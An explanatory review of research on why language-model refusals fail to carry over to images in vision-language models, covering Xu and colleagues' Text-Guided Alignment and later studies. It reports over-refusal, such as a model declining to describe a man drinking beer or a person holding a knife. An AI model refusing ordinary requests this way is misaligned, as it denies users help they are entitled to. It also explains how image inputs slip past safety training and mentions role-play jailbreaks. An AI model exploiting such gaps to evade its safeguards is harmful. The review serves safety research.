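# Why Refusals Learned from Text Fail on Images in Vision-Language Models

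## How refusal rates fall when harmful content is shown as an image

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model with added components that let it answer questions about images. The original language model has usually been through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. However, the LVLM often answers when harmful content is shown as an image, even if it would have refused the same content in text. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang et al., 2024) measures this gap, traces it to a mismatch between the model's internal representations of images and text, and proposes a training method to close it.

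### How an LVLM is put together

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, whose simple three-part design many later models follow. An image encoder (in LLaVA, an existing network called CLIP) turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. The backbone is the language model on which the developers build the LVLM; LLaVA uses Vicuna, an open chatbot. A connector between the two converts the image features into a form the backbone can process.

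A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each one. The original LLaVA connector multiplies the image features Z by a single matrix of learned weights, W. The result, H = W · Z, is a series of visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. According to *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025), later models mostly replace the matrix with a small two-layer network that does the same job.

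From that point on, visual tokens and text tokens pass through the backbone's layers as one sequence, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below and updates them using information from the other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 such layers, and it computes each next word of its answer from the top layer's hidden states, whether or not the answer is a refusal.

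Developers train the combined model in two stages. In pre-training, they freeze the encoder and the backbone and train only the connector, on images paired with captions. In instruction tuning, they train the connector and the backbone together, on images paired with questions and answers. Researchers call this process vision-language alignment. Many of the same papers call safety training "safety alignment", but the two have different aims and use different data.

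### Why researchers expected refusals to carry over

LLaVA-style training contains almost no safety data, so nearly all of the finished LVLM's refusals must come from its backbone. There was fair reason to hope that these refusals would extend to images. The connector is meant to map images into the space the backbone uses for words, so if a photograph of a gun lands close to the word "gun", whatever in the backbone reacts to the word should also react to the photograph. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) started from this fusion of all inputs into the language space in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*. If text alone were enough, developers would also not need safety data that combine images and text, which are hard to collect.

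There were also reasons to doubt that an LVLM would keep its backbone's refusals when given images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) cites an earlier account by Wei and colleagues, who used the term "mismatched generalization" for safety training that does not cover everything a model can do. A new kind of input is one thing it may not cover. Instruction tuning also changes the backbone's weights, which could weaken the refusals themselves. The LVLM would then be less safe on text as well as images.

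### The test by Xu and colleagues

To tell these possibilities apart, Xu and colleagues paired 20,531 harmful images in seven categories with machine-written captions, so that they had the same content as an image and as text. The images of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives and insulting gestures came from HOD, a set of 10,631 images that Ha, Kim and colleagues (2023) presented in *A Benchmark Dataset for Harmful Object Detection*. The total of 20,531 counts all of HOD, including 1,548 photographs of blood, a category Xu and colleagues do not list as coming from it. The other 9,900 images, 8,595 pornographic and 1,305 bloody, came from *ToViLaG* by Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023).

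Xu and colleagues tested three LVLMs, among them LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen-VL-Chat, along with the backbones underneath them. They asked each model to describe the content. An older language model, LLaMA-2-7B, then judged the answers. The score is the defence success rate (DSR), the share of harmful inputs to which the model does not give a harmful response. These are the results for guns, with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral:

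| Model | Input | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | Caption | 52.46% |
| Full LVLM | Caption | 51.94% |
| Full LVLM | Image | 1.95% |

After both stages of visual training, the finished LVLM still refused 51.94% of harmful text about guns, about half a percentage point below the backbone's own rate. Visual training had therefore left the model's response to this text almost unchanged. The rate fell to 1.95% only when the picture replaced the caption, so erosion of the backbone can't explain the drop.

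That backbone lets through nearly half of the gun captions, so it may have had little safety to pass on. Xu and colleagues also tried a backbone with more safety training, but the resulting model's DSR on images was still only 3.09% to 10.85%. They give no text score for this model, so the size of the gap between its text and image performance is unknown, but better safety training on text evidently gave very little protection on images.

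### What the defence success rate counts

How much these figures matter depends on what counts as a harmful response, and the standard is strange. Ha and colleagues built HOD for content filters on social media, to keep disturbing or tempting images away from users, especially young ones. Their annotators labelled any bottle or glass they could recognise as alcohol, packets of cigarettes as well as single ones, and every type of knife, including kitchen knives. By their count, alcohol, cigarettes and knives account for 6,785 images, about a third of the total used by Xu and colleagues. The model's task was to describe what it saw, and the responses that Xu and colleagues reproduce include plain descriptions of a beer, a cigarette and a knife. Most people would call those answers correct, and a refusal would badly serve a blind user who had asked what was on the table.

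Wang and colleagues scored similar material differently. They had models caption each toxic image ten times, then used an automatic toxicity classifier to detect offensive language in the captions. LLaVA produced at least one toxic caption for 29.25% of the images, so for roughly 70% the classifier flagged none of the ten captions. These results aren't exactly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because the image set also included violence at protests and the LLaVA version was an earlier one. Even so, a success rate of around 70% under one definition of harm and around 2% under another shows how much the score depends on the definition.

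HOD's difficult photographs give some reason to doubt the judge's scores. Nearly half of the data set (5,163 images) consists of what Ha and colleagues call hard cases, in which objects are small, partly hidden, seen from odd angles or mixed in with others. A standard object detector that they trained only on the ordinary images scored 90.1 on ordinary test images and 53.2 on hard ones (mean average precision, out of 100). More than a third of the gun photographs are hard cases. An LVLM that overlooked the gun would presumably describe the rest of the scene, which ought to count as a harmless response. Yet the DSR for guns was 1.95%, so either LLaVA-1.6-Mistral found almost every gun or the judge counted nearly any description as harmful. If the judge did, the DSR is close to a plain refusal rate, and the drop from 51.94% to 1.95% is still a real drop in refusing but is weak evidence of how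 much harm the answers would do.

Errors in machine-written captions can distort the measured gap between refusal rates for text and images. A caption can name a half-hidden gun outright, which makes the text version easier to refuse than the picture. It can also leave out the harmful content. Wang and colleagues deliberately collected inoffensive captions for toxic images when building ToViLaG, and found enough to cover more than 4,000 images. Naming hidden content widens the measured gap and omitting harmful content narrows it, but the scores don't show which error is more common. Caption errors seem unlikely to explain a fifty-point difference, but they make the exact size of the gap hard to trust.

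A better test would use requests that a model should clearly refuse, keep their meaning the same in text and image form, and count refusals directly.

### The gap in 2026

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested four open models and two closed ones on 972 unsafe requests from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, a safety benchmark that supplies each request both as text alone and as text with an image. In the image version, part of the request appears in the picture and the text refers to it. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response was a refusal.

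| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, text and image | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |

LLaVA-1.6-Mistral appears in both studies, and in both its refusals nearly disappear once an image is involved. The column of differences shows similar falls for newer models (22 to 32 points) and older ones (26 and 41), but the older models started from much lower refusal rates, so the newer models keep a larger share of their refusals. Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and the two closed models all refuse the image version at 60% to 70% of their text rate, compared with 13% for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and under 2% for LLaVA-1.5. Llama-3.2-Vision shows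 the gap even though it doesn't feed visual tokens into the text sequence as LLaVA does. It brings the image in through separate cross-attention layers, which let the text draw on image features.

The two LLaVA models' low refusal rates on text seem to reflect the requests used more than an inability to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that on two other sets of unsafe text requests, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral refused 72.69% of requests in AdvBench and 89.42% in Hex-PHI. LLaVA-1.5 refused 85.96% in AdvBench and 94.81% in Hex-PHI.

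Their scoring treats descriptions in the opposite way to the test by Xu and colleagues. The judge is instructed to count a response as a refusal if it offers cautions, redirects the user, or merely describes the image without doing what the request asked. This rule is sensible for requests that seek instructions. Since a model can evade a request by describing the picture only when there is a picture, the rule should, if anything, raise refusal rates on images and make the gap between text and images look smaller.

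The paper's image refusal rates are also inconsistent, which is harder to dismiss. When Zhang and colleagues compare defences, they report different rates for the undefended models on 772 of the same 972 image requests: 25.39% for LLaVA-1.5, 29.15% for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, 36.53% for Qwen2.5-VL and 61.25% for Llama-3.2-Vision. LLaVA-1.5's earlier rate of 0.62% on all 972 requests is about six refusals, but 25.39% of 772 is 196, so the two figures can't both describe the same answers scored in the same way. On the second set of numbers, the gap between text and image refusal rates nearly disappears for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (30.35% on text against 29.15% on images) and grows to about 45 points for Qwen2.5-VL. The exact percentages for any one open model therefore deserve a good deal of caution, but Qwen2.5-VL's fall is large in both sets, which makes it better evidence than the LLaVA results.

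Models also don't always give a harmful answer when they fail to refuse. In the same comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision rated 86.01% of undefended Qwen2.5-VL's answers harmless, although the model had refused only 36.53% of the requests. For LLaVA-1.5, the harmless share was 61.40%.

The models may refuse less often because they don't understand the image version of a request. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether the paired prompts had the same intent. The two judges rated 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs, respectively, as matching. This evidence is limited because the judges were given only the text part of the image version, so they couldn't check for a harmful phrase that was supposed to be in the picture.

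The other check examined the responses in which the four open models failed to refuse. GPT-5.4-mini compared each response with the original text request and classified it as addressing the request, partly addressing it, or off topic. Depending on the model, between 83.05% and 97.67% of the responses addressed the request at least in part. Off-topic answers ranged from 1.16% for Qwen2.5-VL to 16.10% for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral fully addressed the request in only 25.00% of its responses, compared with 69.77% for Qwen2.5-VL and 79.76% for Llama-3.2-Vision. A model that supplies the requested content has understood the request, so this check is stronger evidence than the comparison of prompts. For the newer open models at least, failure to read the image explains few of the missing refusals.

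Including an image does not by itself stop a model from refusing. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (September 2026) describes an experiment on two newer open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers kept an unsafe image and the underlying intent fixed and changed only the wording of the accompanying text, which was openly harmful in one version and innocuous in the other. The hidden states at a middle layer stayed close together on a measure of general meaning but moved clearly apart on a measure of the tendency to refuse, with the openly harmful wording much nearer to a refusal.

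## The explanation from mismatched hidden states

Xu and colleagues trace the missing refusals to particular layers of the backbone. They argue that when a model refuses harmful text, the refusal begins at those layers, which draw on the hidden states of the harmful words. A photograph of a gun produces different hidden states there than a caption describing the same gun. The layers respond to the caption's hidden states but not to the photograph's, so the later layers produce an answer.

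The tested models could describe the harmful pictures, so the meaning of the pictures must have reached the output in some form. The explanation therefore holds only if that meaning was missing, or in the wrong form, at the layers where a refusal would have started. This is plausible because LLaVA-style training corrects an LVLM when its answer is wrong but does not require an image's hidden states to resemble those of matching text at the intermediate layers.

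### Locating the start of a refusal

To choose its next word, a language model multiplies the last token's hidden state at the top layer by an output vocabulary matrix, W. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Xu and colleagues apply the same matrix to the last token's hidden state at every lower layer, as if the model had to answer from there. They can do this because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so lower-layer states stay in roughly the same format as the final one.

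The result is P_j(x), the probability of word x at layer j. For each word, they then compute how much that probability has changed since the layer below:

D_j(x) = log(P_j(x) / P_(j−1)(x))

At each layer, starting from the second, their algorithm finds the word with the largest D_j. It stops at the first layer where that word is an apology, such as "sorry" or "apologize", and takes this as the layer where the refusal begins.

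Here is an invented example with three words and two layers, using natural logarithms:

| Word | Probability at layer 1 | Probability at layer 2 | D_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| A | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.24 |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.18 | 2.20 |

"Sorry" has become nine times as likely, the largest increase of the three, so the algorithm returns layer 2, even though "The" is still the most probable word there. The method is meant to find where the model starts to shift towards a refusal, which can be well before an apology becomes the most likely answer.

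Using a ratio can give very small changes a lot of weight. If "Sorry" had gone from 0.0001 to 0.0009, its D_2 would also have been 2.20. The algorithm's choice of layers therefore needs support from other experiments.

### Evidence from harmful text

Xu and colleagues ran the algorithm on harmful captions that the models had refused. The result varied by caption, so they report a range of layers for each model, from the earliest to the latest. They then measured attention, the set of weights that determines how much information a token takes from each of the others at a given layer. They used GPT-4o to identify the harmful words in every caption and calculated the share of the last token's attention that went to those words. In all three LVLMs, this share peaked at the layers the algorithm had found.

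A model can give a word a lot of attention without the word affecting its answer, so the next experiment is more important. Xu and colleagues blocked attention to the harmful words in five layers at a time and measured the DSR on text again. The DSR fell most when they blocked attention at the layers that the algorithm had found. This supports their argument, whereas a drop alone would not, because hiding a word like "gun" should make a refusal less likely at any layer.

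Later researchers have found refusal-related layers by other methods, though not always in a narrow band. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that adding a vector derived from refused text made models much more likely to refuse harmless inputs, mainly when it was added at layers 19 to 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layers 20 to 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, also applied the output vocabulary matrix at every layer, but they took their refusal words from models' own answers to harmful prompts. The difference between unsafe and safe prompts grew through the middle layers and then shrank, and many layers after the earliest ones showed some difference. Refusal seems to be concentrated in certain layers, but "specific layers" may suggest a more precise location than the evidence supports.

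### Was the refusal learned or instructed?

There is a problem with how Xu and colleagues located the refusals. They added a prompt that told the model to respond "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input was toxic. The algorithm may therefore have found where the model follows that instruction, which need not be where its safety training takes effect. (This objection, and those below to the similarity and caption experiments, come from comparing the paper's methods with its conclusions, not from published criticism of it.)

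Instructions can produce refusals by themselves. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three LVLMs ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. On 2,000 questions from VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about images, the instruction raised the share of questions declined from zero to 32% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 7% to 44% for Phi-3-Vision, and from zero to 13% for a version of LLaVA-1.6. (Their table labels these figures as percentages, but they must be proportions, since its lowest non-zero entry, 0.03, would otherwise mean less than one question.) The instruction also moved the models' hidden states towards refusal, mostly in later layers, even though it was about uncertainty and the questions were harmless.

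The objection is less damaging than it first looks, because to follow the instruction a model still has to detect that the input is toxic, and the argument is about where that detection happens. The masking experiment also seems to have used ordinary refusals, without the instruction to apologise. The models' DSRs on text in the main test, averaged over the seven categories of harm, were about 33% for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, 23% for InstructBLIP (the third LVLM) and 75% for Qwen-VL-Chat. The scales of the masking charts fit those averages, whereas the instruction would presumably have raised the rates. If Xu and colleagues left the instruction out at that stage, the layers they identified using it also matter for refusals without it.

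### Comparing images with their captions

Xu and colleagues also argue that images and text with the same meaning have different hidden states at these layers. For each image-caption pair, they averaged the hidden states of the image's tokens and those of the caption's tokens, then computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As a benchmark, they used the CLIP score for the same pairs, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption. At the refusal layers, the similarity inside all three LVLMs was well below the CLIP score.

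These two numbers aren't directly comparable. CLIP is trained to pull the vectors of matching images and captions together and push mismatched ones apart, so its training directly encourages a high cosine for matching pairs. An LVLM's hidden states aren't trained with that objective, and they come from a different space, where the same cosine may mean something else.

The cosine similarity between a caption and its image can be low even when the image's hidden state contains the caption's meaning. Suppose a caption's average hidden state is a vector m and the matching image's is m + v, where v is the same for every image, at right angles to m and three times as long. The image's vector contains all of m, but the cosine similarity is only 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32. Real models may have something like this shared component. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026)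 reports that removing a dominant visual component from the hidden states made it easier to tell unsafe images from safe ones. Such a component could still interfere with refusals, so the mismatch may well matter, but the gap between the two cosines doesn't measure how much. Comparing each image with its own caption and with other captions at the same layer would be more informative, as would checking whether the images closest to their captions are also the ones the model refuses.

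Other evidence suggests that the refusal layers respond weakly to harm in pictures. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text tokens at these layers. In failed cases where the risk was in the picture, harmful image tokens received only 2.98% of the attention to image tokens. The two shares aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. An image can take up far more tokens than a short request, and 2.98% would be more than a proportional share if the harmful object covered 1% of the picture.

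The researchers also read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model appeared to overlook the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky content without treating it as a safety matter. In one case, it identified the item in the picture as a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. Failures like this fit the narrower version of the argument, in which the model recognizes what the image shows but that recognition doesn't trigger a refusal.

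Jiang and colleagues' results only partly fit the mismatch account. Among jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals, the refusal signal peaked later when the prompt included a generated image than when it was text alone, roughly as the account would predict. But the wording of the request again made a large difference. Direct harmful requests produced a stronger signal than jailbreak prompts did at all layers, with or without a matching image.

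### Adding the caption back

The most ambitious experiment tries to repair the mismatch. Xu and colleagues gave a model a harmful image, took the average hidden state of its caption at a given layer, and added that average to every image token:

new image state = old image state + average caption state

The next layer then received the altered states. The researchers did this for five layers at a time, as in the masking experiment. The DSR on images rose considerably, and it rose most when they altered the layers that the algorithm had linked to refusals of text.

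The recovery was far from complete, at least for Qwen-VL-Chat, the model that refused text most often. Without the change, the average DSR on images was below 1% for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and InstructBLIP and under 5% for Qwen-VL-Chat. The scales of the charts stop at about 25%, 10% and 20% for the three models, so even the best result for Qwen-VL-Chat must have been far below its 75% on text. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because adding an average is a crude way to align two sets of hidden states. It discards word order and leaves the original image states in place.

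A more serious difficulty is that the caption is itself harmful text. Adding its hidden states makes the image tokens more like text, but it also gives the model a second copy of the harmful content, in the form its safety training covered. One would expect refusals to rise even if the image's own hidden states had nothing to do with the original failure. The paper describes no control in which the researchers added a harmless caption or a random vector of the same size, so some of the rise could also come from disturbing the model.

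Later experiments show why such controls are needed. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* computed the average difference between the hidden states of harmful text that a model refused and those of risky image-text inputs that it answered. Adding this difference to risky inputs made the model more likely to refuse them, but it generally had the same effect on harmless questions about images. The effect was much more selective at a few layers just before the refusal layers, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B. Xu and colleagues saw their largest effect at the refusal layers. They used different models and a different vector, so the comparison is loose, but it raises the possibility that their intervention mostly made the models more likely to refuse any input.

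*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) includes stricter checks in a related experiment on refusals of harmless but unanswerable questions. It compares the vector being tested with matched random vectors and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels that mark which questions the model refused. If either kind worked as well, the content of the vector being tested could not explain the effect.

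Researchers can also intervene on hidden states without adding text. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of images in which the same question, such as "Can I swim here now?", is safe with one image and unsafe with the other. They asked three LVLMs for a yes-or-no safety verdict on each image and question. For pairs that a model judged correctly, they replaced the hidden states of the edited part of one image with those from the other. This shifted the verdict in earlier layers. In later layers, the verdict shifted when they instead swapped the hidden state at the final input token, where the model produces its answer.

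Information from image tokens can therefore affect a safety judgement inside an LVLM, but by the later layers that information has apparently moved elsewhere. The test covers only instructed verdicts, not spontaneous refusals, and only cases that the models got right. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also point out that a successful swap shows that the chosen states can influence the verdict, but that further interventions would be needed to show that they are necessary. The same limit applies to the caption experiment. Xu and colleagues found a change that produces refusals, but this doesn't establish that the model had failed to refuse because that change was absent.

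The best-supported part of the argument is that the refusal layers can still be triggered while the model is processing an image. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* uses text alone to derive refusal directions, which separate refused inputs from answered ones in hidden-state space. Adding these directions to the hidden states made models refuse more unsafe requests that included images.

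Image tokens can also trigger refusals without any intervention. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compares ten LVLMs on harmful photographs and on pictures of harmful written text, each paired with a neutral question. The models refused between 10% and 93% of the photographs and between 61% and 100% of the written text. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 57.8% of the photographs and 89.2% of the text. Both kinds of picture enter the model through the image encoder, so using that route doesn't in itself prevent a refusal. The mismatch account would predict the higher rates for written text if legible words produce hidden states closer to those of ordinary text. The rates would also be higher if a written request states a harmful intention more clearly than a photograph can.

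## Text-Guided Alignment and its results

Xu and colleagues blame the mismatch on the loss, the number that LLaVA-style training tries to lower. This loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the words of the reference answer, so it doesn't directly reward matching hidden states. Their remedy, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), adds a second loss that compares the image's hidden states with those of a caption at every layer.

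### How TGA trains a model

TGA uses the same training images as LLaVA-1.5, with 558,000 for pre-training and 665,000 for instruction tuning. It adds two texts to each image. LLaVA-1.5-13B writes the first, a caption. BEIT-3, a model that matches images with text, then retrieves the second, the most relevant entry from a database of about 1.16 million texts. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, the caption might be "a brown dog running along the shore" and the retrieved text "a dog playing in the sand".

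At each training step, the model first processes the caption alone, and the training program records the caption's hidden states at every layer without calculating gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. The caption is therefore a fixed target for that step, and training can only move the image towards it. The model then processes the retrieved text, the image and the instruction together. Because the image tokens can draw on the retrieved text, their hidden states mix information from both.

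The guide loss at each layer is:

−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(−(cos(I, C) − cos(R, C))))

Here I, C and R are the average hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text at that layer, and cos is cosine similarity. If cos(R, C) is 0.5 and cos(I, C) is 0.2, the first term is −0.2 and the second is log(1 + exp(0.3)), or 0.854, so the loss is about 0.654. If training raises cos(I, C) to 0.6, the terms become −0.6 and 0.644, and the loss falls to about 0.044.

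The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second adds to that pull, most strongly when the image is less similar to the caption than the retrieved text is. Xu and colleagues included the second term so that the model would use the retrieved text as a guide without copying it. If the image's states matched the retrieved text exactly, the image would be no closer to the caption than that text is.

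The second term can also fall because the retrieved text moves away from the caption, which doesn't help align the image. In the example, if cos(R, C) dropped from 0.5 to 0.3 while the image stayed where it was, the loss would fall from 0.654 to 0.544. This can't happen in pre-training, when the backbone is frozen, but in instruction tuning the model could lower its loss slightly this way.

TGA sums the guide loss over all layers and adds it to the usual language-modelling loss. The diagnosis behind the method concerns particular layers, but Xu and colleagues report no version that aligns only the refusal layers. TGA's results therefore can't show whether those layers are the ones that matter.

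The backbone is Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a CLIP encoder and a two-layer connector. TGA does not add refusals to the reference answers. If the trained model refuses harmful pictures more often, those refusals most likely come from the safety training that Mistral had already received.

### Results on harmful images

Xu and colleagues tested TGA on the same seven categories of harmful images as before. They compared it with ordinary LVLMs and with textual unlearning, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, which uses further training on text to discourage harmful answers. All three models in this table have a Mistral-7B backbone:

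| Category | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | Textual unlearning | TGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 1.05% | 8.76% | 20.65% |
| Blood | 0.56% | 4.27% | 9.48% |
| Insulting gestures | 0.78% | 16.98% | 22.73% |
| Alcohol | 0.25% | 14.31% | 17.92% |
| Cigarettes | 0.17% | 10.10% | 17.29% |
| Guns | 1.95% | 21.42% | 30.83% |
| Knives | 1.22% | 18.55% | 29.42% |
| Unweighted mean | 0.9% | 13.5% | 21.2% |

The improvement over ordinary training is large and appears in every category. LLaVA-1.6 also had different training data, so it isn't a perfect baseline, but no conventionally trained model in the comparison scored above 5.72% in any category, while TGA's lowest score was 9.48%.

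Still, the model failed to refuse nearly four in five harmful images on average, partly because its backbone had a mean DSR of only 33.8% on harmful text. Dividing the mean image DSR of 21.2% by this text DSR gives a transfer rate of about 63%, compared with under 3% for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral. This ratio helps separate the transfer of refusals from the strength of the original safety training, but it would also rise if TGA made the model more likely to refuse images in general.

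A more cautious backbone would be a good test of whether TGA transfers a fixed share of text refusals. If it does, a backbone that refuses 90% of harmful text should produce an LVLM that refuses well over half of the matching images. Xu and colleagues built an ordinary LVLM on a backbone with more safety training, but they don't report applying TGA to it.

TGA raised the cosine similarity between images and matching text, compared with a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on Mistral with the same data. Since the guide loss directly rewards this similarity, the result mainly confirms that the training worked as designed. It doesn't show that each image moved closer to its own caption in particular, since shrinking a visual component shared by all images could also raise the similarity.

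Xu and colleagues trained TGA on 100,000 examples and corrupted some of the captions by swapping them for others or deleting information. The DSR was 18.57% with no corruption, 18.25% with 10% of the captions corrupted and 17.03% with 20%. This suggests that an automatic captioner's occasional mistakes do little harm. The test doesn't show how much the captions' meaning matters, because at least 80% of them were always intact. Training with every caption assigned to the wrong image would show how much of the gain depends on that meaning. The test also shows that TGA gets most of its benefit from a small part of the data, since the full training set raised the mean DSR only to 21.2%.

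TGA also did better on SIUO, a benchmark of images and requests that are harmless separately but unsafe together. It responded safely 30.77% of the time, compared with 21.56% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 22.16% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Xu and colleagues chose LLaVA-1.5 for comparison because its training data are open, but some of TGA's lead may come from its backbone, Mistral. They rate Mistral as having stronger safety training than Vicuna, which the standard LLaVA-1.5 uses.

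The jailbreak results are harder to use. TGA had the highest DSR on all three kinds of jailbreak tested, but for all seven models, the role-play scores are identical to the average scores on plain harmful images elsewhere in the paper. For InstructBLIP, both tables list 2.95%, which is the sum of its seven category scores in the main results; their mean is 0.42%. The role-play column looks like a copying error, so it shouldn't count as evidence that TGA resists role-play jailbreaks.

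### Comparison with other defences

TGA's advantage over some existing defences is small. ECSO makes a model check its own answer for harm and, if it finds any, answer again from a written description of the image. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ECSO's mean DSR was 19.0%, and TGA's was 0.8 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the category. Wang and colleagues' detoxification training averaged 17.1%.

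Later results put even that lead in doubt. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, tested defences on nearly the same images, with GPT-4o as the judge. ECSO had a DSR of 52.8% when it checked answers as the model produced them. When they used ECSO to prepare safer training data, the resulting model scored 20.3%. Xu and colleagues describe ECSO as a check on finished answers, yet their score for it is much closer to the second figure. The two papers' scores can't be compared exactly because the judges differed, but a change of judge seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

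Zhao and colleagues also list TGA at 21.2%, but their category scores are the original ones rounded to one decimal place, so this isn't a replication.

Their other fine-tuned models are a fairer comparison for TGA. Zhao and colleagues used three methods to find toxic images in LLaVA's training data and trained models on safe answers to those images. These models scored between 17.6% and 23.1%. TGA's score falls within this range even though its reference answers contained no added refusals, which is a point in its favour. Zhao and colleagues attribute the similar results to the small number of toxic images in the training data.

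Xu and colleagues also trained an image classifier to block harmful pictures before they reached the model. They present its DSR of 40.22% as an upper bound for the task, but it is only the performance of one filter. Zhao and colleagues reached 66.8% with a detector that compares CLIP's summary of the image with short descriptions of each harmful category and adds a safety instruction if it finds a match. For someone who only wants to block these categories, a separate detector currently looks much more effective than TGA.

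### The role of the retrieved text

Xu and colleagues describe TGA as transferring text safety to images without safety fine-tuning on visual data. This is accurate for the images and reference answers, but the retrieval database includes 5,000 toxic texts that Vicuna-13B generated across various harmful domains, along with about 1,153,000 ordinary captions with little toxicity.

Few of those toxic texts are likely to match LLaVA's mostly ordinary training images. They could matter more during testing, because the full version of TGA also retrieves a text for each test image. When the image is harmful, BEIT-3 may return one of the toxic texts, giving the model harmful text along with the harmful image. If the model then refuses, it may be responding only to the text.

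An ablation, which removes part of a method to see how much it contributes, provides some evidence against this explanation. Adding retrieved text to LLaVA-1.5 at test time did not significantly improve its safety, while a version of TGA trained and tested without retrieved text was still safer than LLaVA-1.5. Aligning images with their captions therefore seems to help by itself, and the retrieved text adds to the benefit.

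The experiment doesn't show where that extra benefit comes from. LLaVA-1.5 wasn't trained with retrieved text, so it may have made little use of it, whereas TGA had over a million training examples from which to learn that the text was relevant to the picture. Testing the full TGA model without retrieval would separate the effect of training from the effect of the retrieved text at inference. Removing the 5,000 toxic texts from the database would be another simple check. The paper reports neither test.

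### General ability and over-refusal

TGA did not noticeably damage the model's general ability to answer questions about images. The baseline here is the version of LLaVA-1.5 that Xu and colleagues trained on Mistral:

| Benchmark | What it tests | LLaVA-1.5 on Mistral | TGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Science questions with images | 67.9 | 71.7 |
| POPE, random | Whether an object is present | 87.3 | 87.6 |
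| POPE, popular | The same, with common objects | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| POPE, adversarial | The same, with misleading objects | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| SEED-Bench | Multiple-choice questions on images and video | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MM-Vet | Open-ended questions | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The POPE and SEED-Bench scores barely changed, while ScienceQA rose by 3.8 points and MM-Vet by 1.7. The gains may not come entirely from better alignment, since TGA also learned from captions generated by a model almost twice its size.

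These scores make it unlikely that TGA refuses ordinary pictures on a large scale. They are less informative about harmless pictures that resemble the harmful categories, and Xu and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. Some refusals that the paper presents as successes suggest that over-refusal is a problem. Asked to describe a scene, TGA refused a picture of a man in a leather jacket drinking beer, on the grounds that a description might contain harmful content. It also refused pictures of a hand holding a cigarette and a person holding a knife.

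Some of TGA's improvement in DSR therefore comes from extra refusals that most users would consider mistakes. The rate of these mistakes is unknown, so TGA's 21.2% can't be divided into useful and needless refusals.

A high DSR is easy to achieve if over-refusal doesn't matter. Zhao and colleagues instructed LLaVA-1.5 to check each image for harm before answering and to refuse if it found any. The DSR rose to 84.9%, four times TGA's, but the model also wrongly rejected 86.7% of neutral images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* measured refusals of safe and unsafe images separately, a test that TGA lacks. It found that intervening at the layers that produced the most refusals of unsafe images could also make the model refuse safe ones.

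### Whether images and text can be fully aligned

TGA depends on bringing an image's hidden states close to those of its caption. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argued that image and text representations can never match completely, however large the models become, because pictures and sentences carry different information. They found two photographs of small birds on branches with a cosine similarity of −0.06, although their captions scored 0.97. For two city scenes, the images scored 0.96 and the captions 0.44.

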